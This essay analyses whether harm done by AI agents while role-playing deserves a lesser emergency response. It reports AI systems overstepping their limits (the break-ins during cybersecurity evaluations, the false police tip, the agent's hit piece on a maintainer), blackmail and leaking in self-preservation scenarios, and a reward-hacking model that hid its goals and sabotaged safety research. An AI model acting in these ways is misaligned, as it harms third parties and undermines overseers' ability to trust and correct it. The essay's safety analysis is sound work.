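# Whether Persona-Driven Harmful AI Actions Deserve a Lesser Emergency Response

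## What a persona-driven action is, and what an emergency response includes

AI systems built on language models now send emails, run code and spend money on people's behalf. Some of the harm they do happens while they are playing a character or following a fictional scenario. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such harm calls for a weaker emergency response than harm an AI system does in pursuit of its own goal.

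In a hypothetical case, a company that runs negotiation courses sets up an AI system to play Victor Hale, a ruthless chief executive. Its staff also connect the system to a working email account meant for course material. The system writes to a real supplier in Hale's voice and threatens to ruin her business unless she signs a contract by Friday. An engineer at the company finds this embarrassing but not very worrying, because the system behaved as its instructions described and anyone can rewrite the instructions. The supplier, who has never heard of the course, calls the police about the threat.

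An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to act over many steps. A *persona* is a character, such as Hale, with traits and typical conduct, whose behavior a language model produces. *Role-play* means producing a character's behavior, whether or not anyone asked for it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularize the term, proposing it as a way to describe chatbots in everyday psychological terms without ascribing human characteristics to them. A *narrative frame* is the story, scenario or instruction that describes the model's situation and who it is. Hale's frame is in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation.

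### How a language model comes to produce characters

The fullest account of where these characters come from is *The Persona Selection Model*, a February 2026 post by Marks, Lindsey and Olah on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They credit the idea to earlier writers and aim to state it clearly and collect the evidence.

The account starts with pretraining, in which developers train a model on a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads to predict how a text continues. Predicting text about people requires some representation of those people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what each of them wants and knows. After enough such text, it can continue the words of many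 speakers, including fictional robots. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* points out that the model has no default personality at this stage.

Even before post-training, developers can get a crude chatbot out of such a model by laying out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then refines that one character. Developers reinforce helpful, accurate answers and discourage harmful ones, and each example works as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Descriptions of the Assistant gain or lose weight depending on how well they fit the rewarded answers. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead to much wider misconduct, because a person who slips security holes into someone's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways too.

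Some of the evidence for the persona account comes from models' internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in that activity that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, they were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and post-training changed how strongly the traits showed without erasing the directions. This fits the claim that models learn characters first and the Assistant later. Much of the remaining evidence consists of explanations for results that researchers already knew, and with some ingenuity one could have used personas to explain the opposite results. The account is therefore better supported as a way to organize findings than as a theory that predicted them.

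Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all goal-directed behavior in an AI assistant originates in the Assistant character, or whether some of it has another source in the model. On what they call the operating system view, the model only runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. The opposite view compares the model to a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the router view, which lies in between, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among personas, and that mechanism could, for example, keep users engaged even though no single persona aims to. There might also be an intermediate character, an "actor" who plays the Assistant and distorts the part. Or the model might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupted, even though no character planned it.

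One of their experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user announces a coin flip, where heads means a harmless probability problem and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's line with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same model gave the two outcomes about even odds across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences thus affect text that is not in the Assistant's voice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model is a pure text predictor. The result does not settle which of the other views is right.

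Their other doubt is about future models, which may depend less on characters learned in pretraining if post-training becomes much longer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the post, includes the same concern and notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not found the account less useful over that year. Both doubts matter to the engineer in the example, whose calm depends on assuming that there is nothing behind Hale.

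### Four kinds of persona-driven action

A *persona-driven action* is one best explained by the character or narrative frame in play rather than by a goal the model pursues across situations. The definition needs its second half because, if the persona selection model is right, everything a chatbot writes is the behavior of some persona, including that of the ordinary polite Assistant. The label is informative only where a different character or frame would have led to different conduct. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts, and holds that persona and situation together predict behavior. An investigator can therefore ask separately which character the model was playing and what situation it was responding to. Hale's email could have come about in four ways.

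In the version above, someone assigned the role, and assigned roles can change conduct a great deal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models roles designed to make them comply with harmful requests. The models complied 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a role. But *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona followed more harmful requests early in a conversation, then moved toward the behavior of models without one.

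An assigned role also seems to leave the model's picture of the world mostly intact. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined models playing historical figures such as Darwin. It used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. A system prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character in every test, but its internal representation of truth changed little. This is some reason to regard assigned roles as shallow. However, the probes covered factual claims, such as whether light travels through an ether, so they did not measure whether a role changes a model's readiness to threaten suppliers.

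A model can also *drift into a character* that nobody requested. Lu and colleagues measured this drift along a direction in the models' internal activity that runs from the default Assistant to characters very unlike it, such as ghosts and bards. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, help with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the AI's own nature moved them away. The researchers concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. Distance from the Assistant is not harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but only the demon role produced many harmful answers. The best-known case of drift is probably journalist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. According to Understanding AI, the chatbot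 told him that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. On this evidence, a coding agent should drift less than a companion chatbot, although Lu and colleagues tested short conversations, not agents that work for hours.

A *trained-in character* can appear without a prompt or a long conversation, because the model learned it from its training text or from the answers that developers rewarded. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of rogue AI in thought experiments. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and suspect that the model took it from stories about AI.

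How deeply a model adopts such a character depends on the training. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe to score how a model internally represents statements, with 0 typical of false statements and 1 typical of true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per figure raised the scores of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model stood by them in 14.2% of challenges. In models that had become broadly malicious after narrow harmful training, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models defended false claims 56% of the time. With a more thorough method of character training, the rise was 0.124, but the defense rate was the highest of the three, at 62.3%. So "it was only a character" can describe models with quite different internal states.

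The remaining kind is a *simulation belief*, in which the model acts as itself, the ordinary Assistant, but states that the systems and people it acts on are not real. The course company's agent might have done this if the company had never invented Hale and had instead wrongly told the agent that every address in the system was a dummy. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July 2026. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models were working on hacking exercises whose instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic reported that it saw "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

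Acting on a simulation belief has a different cause from acting in a persona, though people understandably call it role-play too. The exercises had fictional scenarios, including one in which Claude played an employee of a made-up company, and in both cases someone can say that the harm happened inside a story. But Hale's threats come from his character, and a courteous executive in his place should not make them, even if the model has every fact about the email account right. An agent with a simulation belief has no such character to replace. It is wrong about the facts, and if that error really drives its conduct, correcting it should be enough to stop the conduct.

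*Trilemma* (2026) separates agents that treat only the workings of their environment as simulated, mostly because they notice the clock advancing with each tool call, from agents that treat the people, the data or the situation as built for them. Only the second kind of agent gives an account that implies the victims are unreal. Stating a belief also doesn't prove that the agent holds it. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributed part of the conduct to *biased reasoning*, a selective reading of evidence that favors continuing the task. "Simulation belief" is therefore best used to mean the stated view, regardless of what led the model to state it.

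### Telling a persona from a lasting goal

All four kinds differ from a goal that the model carries from one situation to the next. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. If the course company's agent threatened suppliers to the same end whether it was playing Hale, working as a scheduling assistant or given no role at all, the Hale persona would explain very little of its behavior. The relevant measure is *frame-dependence*, which is how much of the harmful behavior disappears when someone removes the narrative frame and keeps everything else the same.

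In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) add a second marker, the scope of the goal. A broad goal, such as making money with no upper limit and no excluded means, gives an agent reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Earning ten euros for a donut is a narrow goal. They also explain that the distinction is hard to draw in practice because a very good role-player behaves, by definition, much like the agent it plays, so watching it in a single role reveals little about what it would do outside that role. "Role-play" also has several meanings in the literature. Some authors hold that everything a language model does is role-play, while others assume that a model sometimes plays a part and sometimes acts on its own beliefs and desires. Calling an incident role-play distinguishes it from the model's other conduct only on the second reading.

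Some cases don't fit cleanly on either side, such as a character stable enough to appear in every session. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One day in February 2026, the agent began to refer to Paul as somebody else. This happened because the software supplied Paul's description when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, even though the conversation history was still there.

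Fraile Navarro reproduced the effect. When the system prompt restated the persona, Paul, on every turn, none of 20 test sessions failed. When it did not, 37 of 40 failed, for example by treating Paul as a third party. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions that tested this. Sometimes the change was invisible until the agent was asked who was speaking. Of 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally without the description, only one still identified as Paul.

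Suppose that Paul had been as ruthless as Hale. Berger and Dung, following the philosopher David Chalmers, note that if a model never drops a character, there is little reason to say that it merely plays the character, since the character's aims predict everything the model does. By that standard, a user who had only ever seen the system act as Paul would have good grounds to say that it had Paul's aims. Yet removing one block of text could end the persona, and it seems right to call the conduct persona-driven as long as removing the text reliably ends it. If training has instead built a ruthless character into the model, so that it appears in every session with no text to remove, the character is in practice no different from a lasting goal, and incident responders should treat it as one.

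The other hard case is a thought experiment from Marks and colleagues. A model has learned two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know. In the second case no persona lies, but the system as a whole reliably misleads its users. Bob's character explains each individual answer but not the switching, which recurs across conversations as a goal would, although no persona holds that goal. An investigator who questioned only Bob would miss the problem.

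### The three parts of a response

An *emergency response* is what people do immediately when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. They stop the action, warn those affected, and limit or withdraw the system. Three parts of the response might depend on whether the harm was persona-driven. *Remediation* means changing the system so that the harm is less likely to recur, from editing a prompt to retraining the model. *Urgency* is how fast people act. *Shutdown* means switching off or withdrawing the system, which could be one session, one product, or a whole family of models.

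Anthropic carried out the parts of its response to the July incidents at different times. It began reviewing its records on Thursday, July 23, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified its evaluation partner and the three organizations, though it still hadn't reached one of them when it published its account on July 30. It also announced repairs that would take longer, including continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts and further training. The account doesn't mention withdrawing a model. Anthropic stopped the evaluations before anyone had worked out why the models had acted as they did.

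The claim that role-play deserves a "lesser" response is therefore ambiguous. "Lesser" can mean *slower*, as when the course company waits until Monday to disconnect Hale's email account. It can mean *narrower*, if the company switches off Hale but leaves its other agents running on the same model, or *milder*, if the company rewrites the system prompt without asking the developer to retrain anything. A lesser response can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. For example, the company could cut off the email account within minutes, which would be fast enough for the supplier, while leaving every other agent alone and repairing the fault with two sentences in a prompt.

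## The argument that role-play is less alarming

The engineer who would simply rewrite Victor Hale's instructions is relying on an argument that people seldom write out in full. Its steps are:

1. The narrative frame produced the harmful behavior.
2. The frame is unusual, or people can keep it out of the system.
3. A played character has no goal that outlasts the scene, so it will not hide, wait for a better moment or coordinate with other copies.
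4. Drastic measures are for threats that persist and adapt.

Therefore a lesser response is enough.

Someone can accept this argument and still worry about AI. Some people who defend parts of it expect AI to become catastrophically dangerous, and want to reserve the alarm for systems that could cause a catastrophe. But the conclusion depends on every premise being true. An engineer who is 80% sure of each of the first three, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure that all three are true.

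### Premise 1: the frame produced the behavior

A paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supports this premise. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace was enthusiastic when he began that work, but after long hours studying recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

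Summerfield and colleagues find a similar weakness in many AI experiments. Researchers ask a model to play an assistant with a company objective, write an unethical way to meet it into the story, and call it scheming when the model takes that option. The model may only be following instructions and responding to hints. Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. A model told to recommend dessert A, but also told that dessert B is better, might sometimes recommend one and sometimes the other. This result has the same form as a model sometimes finishing its task and sometimes shutting down, but nobody would cite it as evidence of a threat to humanity. They compare the model to a skilled actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without revealing anything about how he behaves offstage.

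A finding about training also supports this argument. Marks and colleagues note that training a model on insecure code can lead to wider misconduct, but not when the training prompts explicitly ask for such code. The code is the same in both cases, but the request changes what it implies about the character who writes it. By the same reasoning, Hale's threats may be better evidence about his instructions than about the model.

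The word "produced" is misleading because a frame is one cause among several, and it works only on a model that responds to it in that way. A human actor hired to play Hale would probably stop before sending a threat to a stranger's real address. The model didn't stop, and that reflects the model as well as the prompt. Premise 1 supports the argument only if the harm depends on the frame, and showing that requires comparing the model's behavior with and without the frame. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. They argue that the existing experiments are too weak to support strong claims either way, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

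### Premise 2: the frame is unusual, or people can keep it out

The best-known examples of models behaving badly in 2025 came from scenarios that researchers had built to elicit such behavior. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when nothing else would save them from replacement or achieve their goal. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, who went through hundreds of prompts, adding details that helped steer the model toward harm as its only option. These details included an unreachable chief executive, colleagues who had already failed to change the responsible officer's mind, and an imminent replacement.

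Critics regarded the result as staged. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". The software developer Simon Willison described one scenario as "particularly contrived". In it, the executive who plans to shut the model down is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. Summerfield and colleagues add that the blackmail study's own supplementary material acknowledges that the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal. The rate of blackmail in such a story is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an office.

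A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers (quoted in Willison 2026). That explains why the scene was so dramatic, but it doesn't change what the models did in it.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the tests by arguing that models from every major provider behaved the same way, at rates above 80% in the conditions it discusses. This makes a quirk of one model or one lucky prompt an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the frame is common. If all these models learned from much the same stories, a scene with a recognizable plot should lead all of them to the same ending. By thezvi's account, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a more modest claim, presenting the work as an existence proof that safety training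 had failed to rule out such conduct even in odd circumstances.

A staged scenario can still resemble ordinary situations. When nostalgebraist rewrote the blackmail scenario to look more like real office use, Claude Opus 4 still often misbehaved strategically to preserve itself, which he found much more alarming than the original report. One line in the prompt, about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, seemed to matter a lot, although reports conflict on this. thezvi concluded that people will routinely write such lines because they want agents that pursue goals, and that they will connect those agents to more and more information and critical systems. A frame that is rare in this year's records could be standard in products next year. Some misleading frames are already routine. The one in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 was the normal wording of a hacking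 exercise.

Keeping a frame out also requires knowing what it is. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and whose team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a smaller number of fish and seafood recipes with poisonous ingredients. Afterwards the model behaved well in general. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. No company would think of filtering out references to the sea, and Evans's team knew to test for them only because it had chosen the training data.

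Rare behavior can also affect many people when a chatbot has many users. Evans gives the example of a billion people using a chatbot each month, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behavior. If that is the chance per person, a million people would encounter it every month.

The premise has good evidence too. *From 8B to Frontier*, a later test of blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, found rates of 0% to 1% in every condition for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, even when the prompt stated that no human would review their actions. Developers can evidently train a model not to react to a known frame, although these scenarios had been public for some time and the models may partly have recognized them. But DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs and let the executive die in 100%, and safety instructions barely helped.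 A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets 49% of the time, so a model that is safe in one scenario can be unsafe in another. New scenarios also continue to reveal new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Premise 3: a played character has no goal that outlasts the scene

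In an online exchange between people who work on AI safety, one participant argued that a system that sabotages its overseers because it is playing a villain is unlikely to succeed. The systems to worry about would do it for *instrumentally convergent* reasons, meaning that escaping oversight and gaining resources help with almost any ambitious goal. A model playing a villain is still mostly reproducing patterns from its training text. People wrote that text, so the villain's abilities should stay near human level, and nothing has optimized its thinking for gaining power. The participant also argued that a model that praises dictators, gives malicious advice and writes insecure code all at once is not trying hard to achieve any bad end, because looking perfectly well-behaved would be the best way to achieve one.

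The other side doubted that playing a character limits what a model can do. AI assistants already know things that no character in the training text knew, such as the exact syntax for calling software tools, and the model seems to treat the Assistant as a character who has this knowledge. A villain could acquire skills the same way. The first participant also observed that the precise wording of a prompt affects the answer much less than it used to, and took this as a sign that longer training is making models less like characters. The second disagreed, replying that a model can become less like a raw text predictor without becoming less like a character, and the first offered to bet on the question.

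Neither outcome would help the engineer's case much. If characters fade as models improve, "it was only a character" becomes a less likely explanation for what the most capable systems do. If characters remain, capable systems will do their harm through them. Evans leans toward the second possibility. Qureshi reports that Evans currently guesses that most of the sophisticated agency in today's models operates through personas rather than an alien agent underneath, though cheating for reward may be an exception. On that view, one would expect a dangerous goal to be in a persona.

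#### How well models play villains

There is some experimental evidence that played villains are limited. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade fictional characters on a four-level moral scale, then selected 200 from each level: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model they tested received a character profile and a scene, with the instruction to perform as an expert actor. Language models serving as raters then listed every point where the performance departed from the character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

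S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, M is the largest single one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a longer dialogue. A character who speaks six times and slips twice, with severities of 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop from flawed but good characters to egoists was 0.43, compared with 0.09 from egoists to villains. The villains' most heavily penalized traits were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Given a scene in which two schemers from a fantasy novel try to outmaneuver each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats and shoving. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression.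 If the same were true of agents, a role-played villain would be openly aggressive, clumsy and easy to catch.

These results give little support for that conclusion. The score measures how closely a model matches a particular character, not how much damage it could do. A model playing Hale would lose points if it dropped his subtle pressure and openly threatened the supplier, even though the threat would frighten her more. The models in the study only wrote dialogue and had no tools, but a model with tools could delete a database or send a password to a competitor without acting well. The averages also hide differences between models. GLM-4.6, which scored highest as a villain at 2.96, played the two schemers in a tense battle of wits.

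Safety training may not be the right explanation either. Among villains, the trait "loyal" had a higher average penalty (3.74) than "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33), which is odd if models struggle mainly with what their training forbids. Only 23 of the villains were loyal, however. Even if the explanation is right, it is little reason to worry less about a villain that appears because safety training has failed, since that villain may not have the handicap.

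#### Characters that return, and characters that hide

A goal can outlast a role-play scene even if the model itself doesn't retain it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AIs that try to perform well only in ways that someone can check. Their motives may be selfish and unambitious at first, but could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment during use, through shared context or other channels between running copies.

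A character could persist in the same way. Suppose the agent playing Hale keeps notes on its suppliers, and writes that one of them must sign by Friday and must not find out about the course. The role-play stops when the session ends, but on Friday a new session reads the notes and continues the plan, still hiding the course from the supplier. The plan survives even though no model was pursuing it in the meantime. Copies running on the same prompt can act together without the notes, because each of them plays Hale and works toward the same end.

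Other characters hide because hiding is part of the role. After researchers introduced the idea of a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 supplied paperclips as the goal, planned in its private reasoning how to keep it out of the conversation, and gave the user a harmless answer. Because the secrecy was the researchers' idea, the example shows only that the rogue AI of fiction hides its goals.

Evans described a less artificial case to Qureshi, in which Anthropic trained a model in a realistic setting and it learned to cheat on coding tasks. In some examples, when a user asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted as much reward as possible, then replied that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. When researchers had the model work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. Evans suspects that training had changed the character the model plays.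 If so, that character hid its aims, and its misconduct spread from cheating on coding tasks to sabotaging research.

Commenters on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* disagreed about whether ordinary training would remove such a character. One argued that post-training is so much stronger than the influence of stories about bad AI that the outcome depends mainly on which character post-training favors. Another answered that many different characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training. The second point holds even if the first is correct, because training, however strong, cannot separate a good character from one that merely acts well while training lasts.

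### Premise 4: drastic measures are for threats that persist and adapt

Withdrawing a widely used model is expensive, and most of the people who lose access have nothing to do with the incident. Withdrawal can still be justified against an opponent that adapts, because it will look for gaps in any partial repair. But once the course company has deleted Hale's instructions, nothing in the system is working to restore them, so withdrawing the model from everyone else would achieve very little. If developers withdrew models after every such incident, people might also take the measure less seriously when it was needed.

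These points are reasonable, but the conclusion follows only if drastic measures are reserved for threats that persist and adapt. People don't treat other hazards that way. A manufacturer will withdraw a whole batch of medicine if some of it is dangerously contaminated and nobody can tell which packets are affected, even though contamination can't plan or learn.

Claims about persistence and adaptation are also predictions about what an agent will do later. Suppose Hale's agent is working through a list of 400 suppliers and sending one threat a minute. Whether it would get around a repair next week matters for how thorough the repair should be, but an hour's delay now means sixty more threats whether the sender is a persona or a determined schemer. The company could therefore accept all four premises and still have no reason to leave the account connected. The predictions also depend on the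 first three premises, which someone has to investigate while the emails are still going out.

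## The reply that real actions cause real harm

Even if every premise of that argument is true, Victor Hale's supplier still has a threat in her inbox. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar point in 2023, at the end of *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They found it "somewhat reassuring" that a chatbot which seems to want to survive is only playing a character with that wish, but warned readers not to take too much comfort from this. An agent that can send email, post on social media or use a bank account has real effects while it plays a part. If it tricks someone into sending money to a real account, the victim will hardly be comforted to learn that it was only playing a role.

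Another example in the paper shows that the victim's loss depends little on what happens inside the model. A swindler sets up an agent to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play a dishonest dealer well, the agent has to lie to each buyer about whatever that buyer doesn't know. Shanahan and his co-authors hold that the agent doesn't literally intend to deceive anyone, but any buyer who believes it still overpays.

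The reply has three steps:

1. When a language model has tools, its output acts on the world.
2. The effects of an action are the same whether or not the model was playing a character.
3. An emergency response exists to limit those effects.

Therefore the role-play label should make no difference to the response.

Step 1 was partly a forecast in 2023, when tools for language models were new, but it now describes how agents work. Step 2 is true of harm that has already happened. As Shanahan and colleagues put it, once role-play has real effects, the distinction between an agent that plays at acting for itself and one that really does so "starts to look a little moot". Step 3 omits that people also respond to an emergency to prevent another, and the cause of the first is evidence about how likely that is.

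### Why actors don't kill people

A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk took the reply further, arguing that everything a language model does is role-play, so calling an action role-play doesn't excuse it. In this view, an actor who plays a murderer doesn't murder anyone because people keep their values whatever part they play, but a language model has no separate modes for playing and being serious. The commenter compared the excuse to dismissing evidence of crime on the ground that criminals are only playing bad people.

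An actor can play a murderer without hurting anyone, and much of the reason is that the knives on stage are blunt and the guns are empty. The actor's values matter less than this argument assumes. In October 2021, a revolver that Alec Baldwin was holding while rehearsing a scene for the film *Rust* fired a live round and killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins. The failure was in the set, where there should have been no live ammunition, and a jury later convicted the film's armorer, who looked after the guns, of involuntary manslaughter. An AI agent with a working email account is always in a similar position. The text it produces to send a threat is the same in a rehearsal as in earnest, and only the software that receives the text determines whether a real email goes out.

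People also don't always keep their values when they play a role. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners. Archival research later showed that the experimenters had coached the guards. This weakens the study as evidence about human nature, but it is still evidence that people will mistreat others when someone gives them a role and tells them how to play it.

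The claim that models have no gap is also too strong. The open models that Lu and colleagues tested in harmful roles still failed to comply with some harmful requests. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing Darwin mostly kept its own picture of the facts. That finding is less comforting than it looks, because if a model playing Hale still represents the supplier's address as real, it resembles an actor who fires a gun he knows is loaded.

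Shanahan and colleagues have a different reservation about comparing a model to an actor. An actor studies a part in advance and commits to it, whereas a model is more like an improviser. At any moment many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the range narrows as the text grows. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A model that agrees to think of an object doesn't settle on one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

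The same could happen with Hale. One run of his instructions might produce an executive who makes a threat and gives up, and another might produce one who carries it out, so a company that tested him once and saw no harm has learned only about that run. The paper was mainly about models before fine-tuning, and its authors were unsure how well their account would apply after further training. Heavy training probably makes an agent behave more consistently from run to run, but that consistent behavior may still be harmful.

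The remaining part of the commenter's argument is that a model's own restraint is unreliable, and that giving it tools removes the stage that would otherwise compensate for this. Two incidents in 2026 show how this can happen in practice. In both, an AI agent wrote in a voice that readers might call "role-play".

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task labeled as suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026) described the submission as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and he had set this task aside to teach beginners, spending longer writing it up than the fix would have taken.

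The agent, called MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then linked to the post from the discussion of its rejected code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh described this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using fabricated quotations from Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had generated them.

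At first nobody knew whether a person had told the agent to attack. Shambaugh found that its public activity had continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this period, which he considered good evidence that the agent was running on its own.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously with a statement, which Shambaugh published in part. The operator had set the agent up as a "kind of social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous agents, and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.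 Taken literally, one clause of the statement means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the word "not" is probably missing. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads SOUL.md, a file that describes who it is and that the agent may rewrite. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and never stand down when it was right. Under the heading of its only real rule, the file also included instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no elaborate trick for getting around a model's safety training and no instruction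 to harm anyone. The operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. If the operator ordered the attack, then the operator used a powerful tool to harass him, and the label "persona-driven" would be misleading because it draws attention away from the operator.

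If the agent acted alone, the label fits better, since the file describes a proud and combative programmer who might write such a post. But on any natural reading, the attack broke the file's one real rule. The attack can also be explained without the character. The agent's job was to contribute code, a maintainer rejected it, and the agent had a blog. The models themselves could tend to persist after a rejection, whatever the file called them. The file seems to explain the tone of the post better than the decision to publish it, but testing this would require rerunning the same rejection with a plain file in place of Rathbun's.

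The case also bears on whether a played character's aims last beyond the scene. In *Two Hours of War*, a follow-up to the attack, crabby-rathbun (2026) planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. Because the agent can reread its blog, a list like this could carry a character's grievance into later sessions. However, the agent published an apology before the 59 hours were over and attacked nobody else, although it left the original post online. It doesn't seem to have pursued the hostile part of the plan for long.

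### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and that the police should get in touch if it was relevant. It said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe the perpetrator.

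The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and making destructive submissions. But they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on the company's account.

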